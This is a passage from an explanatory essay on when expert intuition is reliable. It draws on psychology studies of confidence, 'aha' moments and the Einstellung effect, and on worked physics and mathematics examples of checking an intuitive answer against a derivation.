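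A manager who hires only the applicants he likes has a similar problem, because he never learns how the others would have done. If 70 per cent of all applicants would have been good at the job, a manager with no eye for talent will still see 70 per cent of his choices succeed. Stockbrokers at least see their bad guesses lose money, but the manager and the physician who spread disease get steady confirmation, so more experience only makes them more confident.

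### How much confidence tells

People mostly can't feel which of their intuitions come from skill. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90 per cent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 per cent of the time. Early studies also found that practising clinical psychologists were no better at psychological diagnosis than psychology students.

One of Kahneman and Klein's examples shows how a confident answer can arise without skill. People are told that Julie, who is about to graduate from university, could read fluently at the age of four, and are asked to guess her average grades. Most immediately think of grades as impressive as her early reading. Without noticing, they have answered an easier question, how precocious she was, and used that answer to predict her grades. If her reading put her two standard deviations above the average child, and early reading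 correlates with university grades at 0.3, the best guess for her grades is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 standard deviations above average, which is good but far from exceptional.

Professionals are especially prone to misplaced confidence in one task when they are skilled at a related one. Financial analysts may judge well whether a company will succeed, and get enough feedback to justify their confidence. They then feel just as sure about whether its shares are underpriced, which is a different question because it depends on what other investors already expect.

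Some professionals know their limits better than others. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters and engineers tend to refuse questions outside their competence, perhaps because their mistakes are obvious and have direct consequences for them. Experts can also be good at noticing odd cases. Some physicians quickly realise that a patient fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. They have practised spotting unusual patients, but recognising when one's own hunch is unreliable is a different skill, and there is little sign that people have it.

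### A wheel that twenty physicists got wrong

Physics meets both conditions about as well as any field, but its experts can still face problems unlike any they have practised on. Singh found this with the spinning wheel that drops onto a floor, slips and then rolls. None of the 20 professors saw that its final speed doesn't depend on friction, and 17 thought almost entirely about either how strong the friction is or how long the wheel slips. Three had seen this type of problem before, including one who didn't remember the answer.

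Their usual techniques did not help. One professor compared the wheel to walking, where pushing harder on the ground makes you go faster, and concluded that more friction would make the wheel faster. Three reasoned from the extreme case of no friction. A wheel on a frictionless floor never starts to roll, so they thought more friction must mean a higher speed. But such a wheel has no final rolling speed to compare. With any friction at all, the wheel reaches the same final speed, though it takes longer on a slippery floor.

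More than half of the professors suspected that some quantity was conserved, and they were right, but none could work out how to use this. The quantity is angular momentum, measured about the point where the wheel first touches the floor. Friction acts along the floor, so its line passes through that point and has no turning effect about it. The wheel starts with angular momentum *Iω*₀ from its spin. When it rolls with spin *ω* and speed *v* = *rω*, it has *Iω* from its spin and *mrv* from its forward motion. Setting these equal gives

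*Iω*₀ = (*I* + *mr*²)*ω*.

For a hoop, *I* = *mr*², so the wheel ends with half its original spin, and friction has removed half its energy. The loss is the same on rough and slippery floors.

Singh also gave the problem to 67 students who had just taken an exam on rolling motion. Seven chose the right answer, but only one gave a sound reason. A quarter to two fifths of a class may share one mistake. Here, 25 students thought friction must slow the wheel down because it opposes motion. Several confused the wheel's spin with its forward speed. The professors rarely made that kind of mistake. They pictured the situation, looked for conserved quantities and considered extremes, whereas many students went straight to an answer. Singh believes the professors would inevitably have solved the problem with enough time. That is plausible, but the conversations lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and most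 of the professors never tried to calculate.

### A familiar checkmate that hides a shorter one

Knowing a problem too well can also mislead an expert. In 2008 the psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet published experiments on the Einstellung effect, in which the first idea that comes to mind prevents people from finding a better one. They showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force a win. One was a five-move smothered mate, a famous sequence in which a player gives up the queen so that a knight can checkmate a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar and took three moves.

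Many players found the smothered mate and missed the shorter, three-move win. In a slightly changed position where the smothered mate no longer worked, comparable players found the three-move win far more often. The familiar solution had kept players from finding a win they were able to find, and it reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker.

The players said they searched for something better after finding the first solution, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. So when experts report that they searched for alternatives and found none, their report may be sincere and still be poor evidence that no alternative exists.

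The strongest players were affected least, so greater expertise did not make people more rigid. The habit of settling on a familiar answer is often harmless. A fire commander who takes the first action that works loses little by missing a slightly better one, and could lose a great deal by continuing to search. The habit does more harm when someone needs the best answer, or when the familiar answer is wrong.

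Klein's premortem, a technique for project teams, may weaken the hold of a first idea. Team members imagine that their plan has failed disastrously, take two minutes to write down why, and read out their reasons. The technique rests on evidence that people think of more criticisms when someone tells them an outcome is certain. It makes people start from a different outcome, which a general request to look for problems does not do. It is not known whether the premortem would have helped the chess players.

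### Statisticians who misjudge small samples

Kahneman began working with the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969 on how researchers choose the size of an experiment. Their subjects knew statistics well, and two had written textbooks on it. In a 1971 paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave this example. You have tested 20 people and got a statistically significant result, with *z* = 2.23. (*z* measures how far a result lies from what chance alone would typically produce.) You now test ten more people. How likely is this second group, taken alone, to give a significant result in the same direction?

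The median answer was 85 per cent. A short calculation gives a very different figure:

1. Assume that the real effect is exactly as large as the one you observed. The expected *z* grows with the square root of the number of people, so for ten people it is 2.23/√2 = 1.58.
2. The second result counts as significant if its *z* is above 1.645, the usual threshold for a test in one direction.
3. The actual *z* varies around 1.58 with a standard deviation of 1, so it has about a 47 per cent chance of being above 1.645.

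Only nine of the 84 respondents gave a figure between 40 and 60 per cent. Anyone who expects an 85 per cent chance of seeing the effect again will be tempted to abandon a real effect when the second group doesn't show it, even though that result was slightly more likely than not. An 85 per cent chance would require about 29 people in the second group instead of ten.

Everyone in the study could have done this calculation, but when they answered by intuition, they didn't apply the rules they knew. Their work does little to correct these intuitions, because researchers rarely repeat the same experiment many times, results arrive months apart, and a failure always has other possible explanations, such as a badly run session. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to compute sample sizes and ignore their intuitions. The study shows that training and experience had not fixed trained statisticians'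 quick answers, but it doesn't show that they reason badly when they calculate.

### Patterns that hold for a while

Mathematicians who look at small cases are also judging from a sample. For example, straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide the inside of the circle into regions. If no three lines cross at the same point inside the circle, one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Anyone who remembers other doubling patterns will expect 32 for six points, but there are 31.

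A derivation explains why. Begin with an empty circle, which is one region, and add the lines one at a time. A new line cuts one more region in two each time it crosses an existing line, and one more when it reaches the far side. So the total is 1, plus the number of lines, plus the number of crossings. Each line needs two points, and each crossing comes from exactly four points, because two lines cross only if they are the diagonals of a four-sided figure. With *n* points the number of regions is therefore

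1 + C(*n*, 2) + C(*n*, 4),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* things from *n*. Six points give 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

| Points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 57 |
| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The early doubling also has an explanation. The formula equals the sum of the first five numbers in row *n* − 1 of Pascal's triangle, counting from row 0. The whole row adds up to 2^(*n* − 1), and for up to five points it has at most five numbers, so the formula includes them all. At six points the row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and the formula leaves out the final 1.

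The circle pattern breaks soon enough for a patient student to notice. The mathematicians David and Jonathan Borwein studied one that lasts longer. The area under the curve sin *x*/*x* from zero to infinity is π/2. Multiplying the curve by sin(*x*/3)/(*x*/3) leaves the area at exactly π/2, and so does adding the matching factors for 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. Adding the factor for 15 reduces the area by about 0.00000000002, which someone computing both areas to ten decimal places would not see.

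The break becomes predictable once the integral is written in terms of random steps:

1. The factor sin(*ax*)/(*ax*) is the average of cos(*tx*) when *t* is a random number between −*a* and *a*. A product of several such factors is the average of cos(*Sx*), where *S* is the sum of the random numbers, one for each factor.
2. The integral of (sin *x*/*x*) cos(*Sx*) from zero to infinity is π/2 if *S* lies between −1 and 1, and zero if *S* lies outside that range.
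3. The whole integral is therefore π/2 times the probability that *S* lies between −1 and 1.

With factors up to the one for 13, *S* is at most 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/9 + 1/11 + 1/13, or about 0.955, so it always stays within the range and the probability is exactly 1. Adding 1/15 raises the maximum to about 1.022. *S* can then fall just outside the range, but only if all seven random numbers are close to their limits in the same direction, which has a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion.

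In 1919 George Pólya guessed that, however far you count beyond 1, at least half of the numbers so far have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Among the numbers from 1 to 10, five have an odd number of prime factors and five have an even number. In 1942 Albert Ingham gave a theoretical reason to doubt the conjecture. He showed that it would require unlikely relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture must fail somewhere, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found that it first fails at 906,150,257.

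Each new case that fits a pattern should make a mathematician somewhat more confident in it, but how much depends on whether the pattern could have failed there. A hundred checks of Pólya's conjecture on small numbers provide little evidence about large ones, and every number that anyone can check is small compared with most numbers. In Hogarth's terms, the cases available for learning don't match the cases that the claim covers.

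Mathematicians can sometimes tell in advance where a pattern will fail. Lipton's intuition is that primes behave like random odd numbers that become rarer at the right rate. This suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, which most number theorists believe. It also wrongly suggests that there are infinitely many triples such as 3, 5 and 7. That is the only one, because one of *p*, *p* + 2 and *p* + 4 is always a multiple of 3, and the only prime multiple of 3 is 3 itself.

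### How often a sudden solution is right

Some intuitions come with a feeling of insight, the "aha" that Poincaré had on the bus and that sometimes misled him. The psychologist Carola Salvi noted in Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* that this feeling might have a good reputation only because people tend to report the insights that worked.

*Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) describes four experiments with word puzzles, picture puzzles and mixtures of both. Participants had 15 seconds for each problem and said afterwards whether the answer had come suddenly or step by step. According to Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis*, 93.7 per cent of the sudden answers were right, compared with 78.3 per cent of the step-by-step answers.

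Salvi and colleagues argue that insight solutions are more accurate because people working step by step always have a partial result they can turn into a guess when time is running out, while people waiting for an insight have nothing to offer until it arrives. People solving by analysis did give relatively more wrong answers, while those relying on insight more often ran out of time. If this is right, much of insight's advantage comes from the deadline and might shrink for someone with a week to work on a proof.

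The result has held up with other puzzles. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, gave more than 400 people three kinds of puzzle in which one answer has to fit several clues, such as finding the word that goes with cottage, Swiss and cake (cheese). Answers that people attributed to insight were right 63, 38 and 63 per cent of the time, and those they attributed to analysis 38, 19 and 34 per cent. Insight was more accurate on all three kinds, but on the second it was still wrong more often than right. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* reports a correlation between accuracy and the feeling of insight of 0.40 on puzzles that usually call for insight and 0.24 on other problems. Even on the insight puzzles, the feeling accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

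A newer experiment casts doubt on psychologists' usual view that an "aha" feeling is a sign that someone has just seen a problem in a new way. In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) gave 377 students four puzzles, such as turning a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three. For each puzzle, the students wrote down the first move they thought of, tried to solve it within three minutes and rated from 1 to 5 how much their solution felt like an "aha".

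Right answers did get higher ratings, averaging 3.60 on the coin puzzle compared with 2.25 for wrong ones. But the highest ratings came from students whose first move was correct and who apparently never needed to change their minds. On the two matchstick puzzles, students who started wrong and then found the answer gave ratings no higher than those who got it wrong. Wiley and Miller think people infer the "aha" partly from pleasure at having an answer and from how easily it came. They can't rule out that some students changed their view of the puzzle before writing down a first move.

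If ease and pleasure help produce the feeling, an experimenter should be able to produce it with a false statement. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The dark side of Eureka* by scrambling a word in each statement. A participant might read that "ithlium" is the lightest of all metals, work out the word and then rate how true the statement seemed. Half of the statements were false, according to Matthew Warren's summary for the British Psychological Society. The 300 participants rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false. The effect was largest, at about 0.63 standard deviations, when solving it gave them an "aha".

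This may be partly because people solve an anagram more easily when they already half-believe the statement. But solving a scrambled word is no evidence for a claim about metals. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues later found the same effect on broad beliefs about the world and replicated it directly, with 3,000 people across the two studies. A further experiment with 1,564 people suggested that the "aha" must come at the same moment as the claim for the effect to occur, but the difference between the two timings was not statistically significant.

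False insights feel somewhat weaker than true ones. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) reliably produced false insights by getting people to think about a topic and then showing them an anagram that looked like a word from that topic but solved to a different one. People had "aha" moments for the wrong word, though less intense ones than for right answers. A very strong feeling is therefore slightly better evidence of a right answer than a faint one, at least in puzzles with a single answer.

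The "aha" feeling can also make people worse at using feedback. In an experiment in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, participants compared their own solutions with the correct ones and marked themselves right or wrong. The wrong solutions they marked as right had an average "aha" rating of 3.29, compared with 2.44 for the wrong solutions they marked as wrong.

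## How do scientists check an intuitive answer against a derivation?

People who get an "aha" from a wrong answer may mark it as right even while looking at the correct solution. Physicists make this mistake less likely by habitually guessing a result before calculating it. John Wheeler, an American physicist who worked on nuclear fission and black holes, turned the habit into a rule: "Never make a calculation until you know the answer." Today in Science History lists it as Wheeler's First Moral Principle.

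Wheeler used "know" loosely, to include having a guess. The rule comes from *Spacetime Physics*, an introduction to relativity that he wrote with Edwin Taylor. In the longer version on Goodreads' *Spacetime Physics Quotes*, Wheeler asks readers to make an estimate before every calculation and to try a simple argument, for example from symmetry, before every derivation. Readers should guess quickly and by instinct, since nobody else needs to hear the guess. A right guess strengthens the instinct, and a wrong one brings "the refreshment of surprise".

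### Why the guess has to come first

Suppose a 3 kg mass and a 1 kg mass hang from opposite ends of a light string over a light, frictionless pulley. A reasonable guess is that the heavier mass, once released, accelerates more slowly than a dropped stone, perhaps about half as fast, because it has to pull the other mass up. The calculation gives 4.9 m/s², which is half of *g*, the acceleration of a dropped stone. This match is evidence for both the guess and the calculation, because the calculation could have given 2 or 20 m/s² instead.

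Someone who sees the 4.9 first and then asks whether it feels right learns much less. If a slip had produced 6.5, they could have justified that too, by reasoning that 3 kg is much more than 1 kg and so the heavier mass falls almost freely. Because they could have accepted either number, their intuition doesn't test the answer. A vague guess is also a weak test, since "less than *g*" rules out 20 but not 6.5.

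Even when people guess first, they still tend to look for errors when a result surprises them and to stop when it doesn't. To avoid this bias, some physicists use blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves until they have settled the method. Taylor, in his account of writing the book with Wheeler, describes a man who kept separate days for having ideas and for attacking them, and who examined his raw thoughts "under the blackest presumption of error" on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays.

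The rule of guessing before calculating was easier for Wheeler to follow than it is for most people. The physicist Richard Feynman assumed that Wheeler must have worked out certain answers in advance, and only later realised that he saw them at once. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *‘Retarded Learner’* quotes Feynman as writing, "I had to calculate, but he could see." But even a wrong guess is useful, because it shows the person who made it an expectation that needs correcting.

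Calculating without any expectation of the answer can lead to mistakes. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known demonstration in which primary school children were told that a boat carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. Most of them combined the two numbers to get an answer. Adding the animals gives 36, which is a plausible age for a captain, so checking the size of the answer would not have revealed the mistake.

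### From dimensions to a second derivation

The derivation for the pulley takes two equations. Call the masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, the pull of the string *T* and the acceleration *a*, counted as positive when *m*₁ falls. Newton's second law gives

*m*₁*g* − *T* = *m*₁*a* for the first mass and *T* − *m*₂*g* = *m*₂*a* for the second.

Adding them removes *T* and leaves

*a* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)*g* / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

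Suppose someone answers by intuition. They reason that the first mass has weight *m*₁*g*, the second pulls back with weight *m*₂*g*, and *m*₁ is the falling mass, so the acceleration must be (*m*₁ − *m*₂)*g*/*m*₁. For 3 kg and 1 kg, this gives two thirds of *g*, or 6.5 m/s². The formula is wrong, but the error takes some effort to discover without the derivation.

Checking dimensions takes a few seconds. An acceleration is a length divided by a time squared, and so is *g*. The false formula passes because its units of mass cancel. The check would rule out (*m*₁ − *m*₂)*g*, which is a force, but it can't detect a wrong pure number, such as an extra factor of 2. It also works outside physics. Eichenlaub and Redish asked students how many people each pizza must feed if sixteen students share *N* pizzas. Many had trouble choosing between *N*/16 and 16/*N*, and two of them settled it by noticing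 that 16 is a number of students and that the answer must be one too.

Checking a limiting case takes a little longer because the person has to know what should happen there. If the masses are equal, they balance and *a* should be 0. If *m*₂ is zero, nothing holds the first mass back and *a* should be *g*. The false formula gets both right, but this is weak support for it because its only error, a missing *m*₂ in the denominator, makes no difference when the numerator or *m*₂ is zero. The error shows up when *m*₁ is zero. The second mass should then fall freely, with *a* = −*g*, but the false formula divides by zero.

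People tend to test a formula on a familiar case first. Eichenlaub and Redish asked students to pick the formula for the area of an ellipse with half-widths *a* and *b*. Every student thought of testing the circle, where *a* = *b*, but none thought unprompted of an ellipse squashed almost flat. One student, Alma, found two formulas that passed the circle test, could not tell which was right and chose the wrong one, π((*a* + *b*)/2)². As *a* shrinks to zero, the area should also shrink to zero, as it does in the correct formula, π*ab*, but Alma's formula gives π*b*²/4. When the interviewer suggested a long, skinny ellipse, most students used it to find the answer.

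Physicists also use limits to check new theories. The Yukawa potential, *q*e^(−*mr*)/*r*, describes a force carried by a particle of mass *m*. Setting *m* to zero turns it into *q*/*r*, the potential between electric charges. This is the correct result because the particle that carries the electric force has no mass. Hofmann and colleagues asked 31 physicists at one university about such strategies. The physicists called them indispensable and thought students find limiting cases harder than checking dimensions.

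Symmetry gives a sharper test of the pulley formula. The two sides differ only in their labels, so swapping the masses should reverse the acceleration's direction without changing its magnitude. With 1 kg as *m*₁ and 3 kg as *m*₂, the true formula correctly gives −*g*/2. The false one gives −2*g*, so the 3 kg mass's downward acceleration rises from two thirds of *g* before the swap to twice the acceleration of free fall.

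A cleverer false formula survives even this. The table adds one that replaces each mass in the true formula with its square.

| Masses | (*m*₁ − *m*₂)*g*/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) | (*m*₁ − *m*₂)*g*/*m*₁ | (*m*₁² − *m*₂²)*g*/(*m*₁² + *m*₂²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *m*₂ = 0 | *g* | *g* | *g* |
| *m*₁ = 0 | −*g* | no finite value | −*g* |
| 3 kg and 1 kg | *g*/2 | 2*g*/3 | 4*g*/5 |
| 1 kg and 3 kg | −*g*/2 | −2*g* | −4*g*/5 |

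Energy conservation rules out the formula with squares, even though it has the right dimensions, limits and symmetry. When the 3 kg mass has fallen 1 m and the other has risen 1 m, gravity has supplied (3 − 1) × 9.81 × 1 = 19.6 J. At the formula's acceleration of four fifths of *g*, the two masses would have 31.4 J of kinetic energy. At two thirds of *g* they would have 26.2 J, which is also too much, while half of *g* gives the required 19.6 J.

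An order-of-magnitude estimate is less useful here, since 4.9, 6.5 and 7.8 m/s² are all believable, but it would catch a misplaced decimal point that gave 49. Such estimates work best when people can picture the answer. Eichenlaub and Redish describe four students who estimated how long a submersible takes to sink 1,000 m. The students treated it as falling through empty space, calculated about 14 seconds and, after some argument, accepted the answer. When the interviewer told them their submersible would hit the sea floor at roughly 300 miles per hour, they burst out laughing. They had a good sense of speed in miles per hour but little sense of whether 14 seconds was reasonable.

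Putting numbers into an intermediate step can show where a formula goes wrong. In mathematics, this often means counting a few small cases by hand. For the pulley, it means calculating how hard the string pulls on each mass. If the 3 kg mass accelerates downwards at 6.54 m/s², the string must pull it up with 3 × (9.81 − 6.54) = 9.8 N. Accelerating the 1 kg mass upwards at the same rate takes 1 × (9.81 + 6.54) = 16.4 N. But a light string over a light, frictionless pulley pulls equally hard at both ends, so the formula must be wrong. At the correct acceleration of 4.9 m/s², the string pulls with 14.7 N at both ends.

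The most expensive check is a second derivation by another route. The energy check becomes one if the acceleration stays unknown. Gravity supplies (*m*₁ − *m*₂)*gh* over a fall of height *h*, the moving masses carry ½(*m*₁ + *m*₂)*v*², and steady acceleration gives *v*² = 2*ah*. Setting the two energies equal gives the true formula again, without the pull of the string appearing anywhere. Someone who had made a sign error in one of the force equations would be unlikely to make a matching error here. Going over the first derivation again would also take time, but the person might misread the same line twice. (In mathematics, a proof assistant can do this kind of line-by-line checking.)

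The two derivations are not fully independent, though, because both assume the pulley has no mass. If it is a solid disc of 2 kg and the string doesn't slip, turning the disc takes as much effort as moving another 1 kg in a straight line. The acceleration is then 2*g*/5, or 3.9 m/s². Both derivations would still give 4.9 m/s², so comparing them would not reveal the error.

### How much agreement is worth

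If two independent methods are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, an answer they agree on is right about 98.8 per cent of the time.

Even a small overlap in the two methods' errors makes their agreement much less reliable. Suppose a shared misconception, like the weightless pulley, misleads both methods in 5 per cent of cases, and each is right 90 per cent of the time overall. In the other 95 per cent of cases, each then errs independently about 5.3 per cent of the time. Both methods are right in 85.3 per cent of all cases and both are wrong in 5.3 per cent. An answer on which they agree is therefore right about 94 per cent of the time, so the risk of error is almost 6 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent if all their errors were independent.

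If an intuition and an independent derivation are each right 90 per cent of the time and they disagree, the odds between them are even, because each is the only correct one in 9 per cent of cases. If the derivation is instead right 99 per cent of the time, the odds favour it by 11 to 1, which still leaves the intuition about an 8 per cent chance of being right. When two equally reliable methods disagree, a third independent method that is right 90 per cent of the time raises the probability of the answer it supports back to 90 per cent.

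Agreement counts for more when the answer is a number, because two independent mistakes rarely produce the same number. If two independent methods were each wrong 10 per cent of the time, with the same ten equally likely wrong answers, both would give the same wrong answer in 0.1 per cent of cases, and an agreed answer would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. People seldom know how reliable their methods are or how often they fail together. Still, the arithmetic suggests that when two methods agree, it is often better to look for an assumption they share than to repeat either of them.

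### When guess and derivation disagree

When an intuitive answer and a derivation disagree and each seems equally likely to be right, it is better to look for the error than to pick a side by temperament. The error may be in the derivation, in the intuition, or in the translation between them, when the symbols describe a slightly different situation from the one the person had in mind. To find it, a scientist can go through the derivation line by line and stop at the first line that seems wrong.

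This check works only if each line of the derivation has a physical meaning. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell told his audience at King's College London in 1860 that he would set out calculations so that "every step may be capable of some physical interpretation", as Hofmann and colleagues quote him. Someone who expected the pulley to give an acceleration of two thirds of *g* would accept the first equation but question the second, *T* − *m*₂*g* = *m*₂*a*. They had assumed that the string pulls with a force equal to the weight of the lighter mass, but in this equation *T* is larger than that weight whenever *m*₂ accelerates upwards.

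The equation is right, because the string must pull on the lighter mass with more than its weight to get it moving. The intuitive answer is correct for a different problem, in which a hand replaces the 1 kg mass and pulls down on the string with a steady 9.8 N. The 3 kg mass then does accelerate downward at two thirds of *g*. The corrected intuition is that a hanging mass slows the other side through both its weight and its inertia.

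The clash is more startling in a puzzle about a rope that fits tightly around the Earth's equator. Someone adds 1 m to it and raises it evenly all the way round. How high does it hang above the ground? One metre is nothing next to 40,000 km, so it is natural to expect a gap too thin to see. But if *R* is the Earth's radius and *h* the gap, both in metres, then

2π(*R* + *h*) = 2π*R* + 1, so *h* = 1/2π ≈ 0.16.

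The rope hangs 16 cm above the ground, high enough for a cat to walk under. *R* has cancelled, so adding 1 m to a rope around a football would also raise it by 16 cm.

Nobody is likely to object to the first equation, which only uses the formula for the circumference of a circle. People are more likely to object when *R* disappears, because the extra metre has to stretch around the whole planet. They are right that it is spread thinly, since each metre of the original rope gets only about 25 billionths of a metre. The mistake is to treat this share as the height of the gap. The radius grows in the same proportion as the rope, so each of its 6.4 million metres also gains 25 billionths of a metre, which adds up to 16 cm.

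A person may accept this and still find the result strange. A square planet makes it easier to picture. Along each straight side, the raised rope is exactly as long as the ground below it, so the sides use none of the extra metre, however long they are. The extra metre all goes into the corners, where the rope bends around four quarter-circles of radius *h*. Together these make a full circle of length 2π*h*, which must equal one metre, so *h* is again 16 cm. On a round planet the rope bends along its whole length, but it still makes only one full turn, so it needs the same extra length.

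Here the derivation was right and the intuition needed correcting, but the same search can expose a bad derivation. If someone had written 2π*R* + *h* for the length of the raised rope, they would have got a gap of 1 m. By asking what that expression means, they would find that it adds a height to a length of rope, as if the extra rope ran straight up.

Finding the exact source of the discomfort can take a long time. *What does it mean to "make sense" of physics?* reports that students are often frustrated, even angry, when their intuitions don't fit what they observe. It also describes how they have to approach a problem from many angles before they can say what bothers them, after which the problem is often much easier to resolve. Physics students are especially tempted to skip this work because they can always fall back on the equations. Those who skip it get the right answer for the rope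 but will probably misjudge the next problem of the same kind.

### What scientists describe doing

Research problems, unlike textbook puzzles, don't have known answers. To find out how professionals handle them, Price, Kim and colleagues (2020) interviewed 52 experienced scientists, engineers and doctors for *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*. The researchers used 22 loosely structured interviews to list the decisions people make while solving problems. In 31 further interviews, experts talked through a problem from their own work that they had eventually solved, and the researchers noted which decisions came up.

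The researchers identified 29 decisions, such as which simplifications to make and what information to collect. The average interview contained 85 per cent of them, whatever the field. Several of these decisions are checks. Experts compared new results with what they had expected, asked whether a surprising result was a real anomaly or a chance variation (71 per cent of interviews), and rechecked whether their simplifications still held (77 per cent). They also judged how good a solution was, in part by looking for ways it might fail.

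All 31 experts had adopted early on what Price and colleagues call a predictive framework, a mental model of the main features of a problem and how they affect each other. An ecologist, for instance, had one for how environmental conditions and genetic differences between species affect migration. Before the data arrived, experts ran these models in their heads to predict what they would see, much as Wheeler recommended. They revised the models as results came in.

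One doctor described a patient with liver failure and an existing diagnosis of HIV. Some features of the case made him doubt the HIV diagnosis, so his team looked for an illness that could cause liver failure and also produce a false positive on an HIV test. They came up with Q fever, a bacterial infection. The doctor's doubt gave the team a reason to question the test result, but a good explanation still had to account for that result as well as the patient's symptoms.

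The experts followed no fixed order. They jumped back and forth between decisions and often made several at once, so a list of checks ranked by effort doesn't show the order in which people use them. Experts may also fail to mention steps that have become automatic. *Helping students become proficient problem solvers Part I* (2023) suggests that they often solve familiar problems without consciously planning or evaluating, so they may not be aware of everything they do. Price and colleagues partly got around this by inferring decisions from what the experts did as well as what they said.

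The volunteers came from the researchers' own networks and described only problems they had solved. Their accounts include many dead ends, but the study would leave out a scientist who made the same checks and never solved the problem. The study gives good evidence that experts in many fields say they compare results with predictions, but it gives no evidence about how many errors they catch by doing so.

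### Extreme cases as practice

Checking extreme cases can build intuition as well as test an answer. The physicist James Nearing, whose textbook Eichenlaub and Redish quote, tells students that they are not done when their answer matches the one in the back of the book. He wants them to push each quantity in the formula to its limits and ask whether the result makes sense. He says that they will find their own mistakes this way and develop an intuition for how the equations and the world they describe should behave.

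Eichenlaub and Redish set out the procedure in steps:

1. Pick a quantity in the problem and imagine it becoming very large, very small or equal to some special value.
2. Decide by intuition what the physical system would do.
3. Work out what the formula gives in the same case.
4. If the two match, trust the formula a little more and try another quantity. If not, find out whether the intuition or the formula is at fault.

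In the second and third steps, the learner has to connect a picture with an equation, and gets feedback on both in each round. Eichenlaub and Redish interviewed life-science students in an introductory physics course to see what learners do with this connection.

Three of the students had to find the stiffness of two springs joined end to end. Stiffness is the spring constant *k*, the pull needed for each metre of stretch. They added the two constants. Later the interviewer asked what would happen if one spring were much stiffer than the other. They correctly replied that the softer spring would do nearly all the stretching, so the pair would be about as stiff as the soft spring alone. If the springs had constants of 10 and 1,000 N/m, a pull of 1 N would stretch the first by 10 cm and the second by 1 mm, or 0.101 m in total. The pair's constant would therefore be 1/0.101, or 9.9 N/m, while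 addition gives 1,010 N/m. One student, Myra, wrote down a correct equation for the total stretch, one step from the answer, but the group did not pursue it and went back to adding.

Another student, Bert, had a mass *m* hanging over a pulley and pulling a mass *M* along a frictionless table. Because of a sign error, he got an acceleration of *mg*/(*m* − *M*) instead of *mg*/(*m* + *M*). When prompted to try extremes, he saw that under his formula the blocks would reverse direction if *M* became the larger mass, so he rejected it. He then used the same kind of reasoning to build a new formula. The acceleration has to shrink as *M* grows, so *M* must go in the denominator. Eichenlaub and Redish compare such reasoning to a famous 1967 particle physics paper in which Steven Weinberg listed properties that an equation had to have until only one equation was left. Bert did not get that far. He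 came across the correct formula but rejected it because he wrongly thought it treated the two masses alike.

The students had strong, accurate intuitions about the extremes but got stuck turning them into algebra. This is encouraging for the method, but the interviews were exploratory, and Eichenlaub and Redish chose episodes that interested them. They did not test whether practice with extreme cases improves people's later guesses. Nearing's claim that such practice builds intuition is plausible because the practice provides feedback, but the claim rests mainly on teachers' experience.

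Eichenlaub warns that students learn little from checking by rote. As evidence, he cites *When procedures discourage insight* (2017), in which Kuo, Hallinen and Conlin studied the standard advice to start a mechanics problem by drawing a diagram of all the forces. They concluded that reminding students of standard procedures narrows their view of what counts as good problem solving. Stockholm University's *Are we obstructing creative problem solving among students* calls starting with a force diagram safe and effective, but says it may get in the way of creative solutions.

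In the pulley problem, someone who treats both masses as a single 4 kg object, pulled by the weight of the 2 kg difference, gets *g*/2 in one line. A student who draws a diagram for each mass gets the same answer from two equations but may never notice the shortcut. The study supports Eichenlaub's warning only by analogy, because it was about how students start a problem and his warning is about how they check the result. Price and colleagues similarly report, in a summary of earlier research, that teaching problem solving as a series of steps often got students to follow the steps without making them much better at solving problems.

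Redish's alternative is to make the check the problem. A conventional exercise gives students a formula and numbers to put into it. In one of his quizzes, students instead saw an equation for the voltage across a cell membrane that lets through only one kind of ion,

*c*₁/*c*₂ = e^(−*q*Δ*V*/*k*_B*T*),

and had to say whether raising the temperature *T* would raise, lower or not affect the voltage Δ*V* if the concentrations *c*₁ and *c*₂ stayed the same. Nobody tells them to try an extreme case, but imagining a very high temperature is a quick way to the answer. The left side is fixed, so the exponent must be too, and a voltage that has to keep pace with *T* must grow with it.

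## How often do the checks themselves fail?

Nobody knows how often scientists' checks fail, because nobody can count the mistakes that everyone missed. Historians and psychologists have learned more about how checks fail. One common reason is that people stop checking too soon. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes experimenters whose result disagrees with accepted theory. They look for a bug in the analysis, probably find one, and keep fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. Every fix may be correct, but they make the mistake of stopping when the result agrees, instead of when they honestly believe that no large error remains.

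### Stopping at the expected answer

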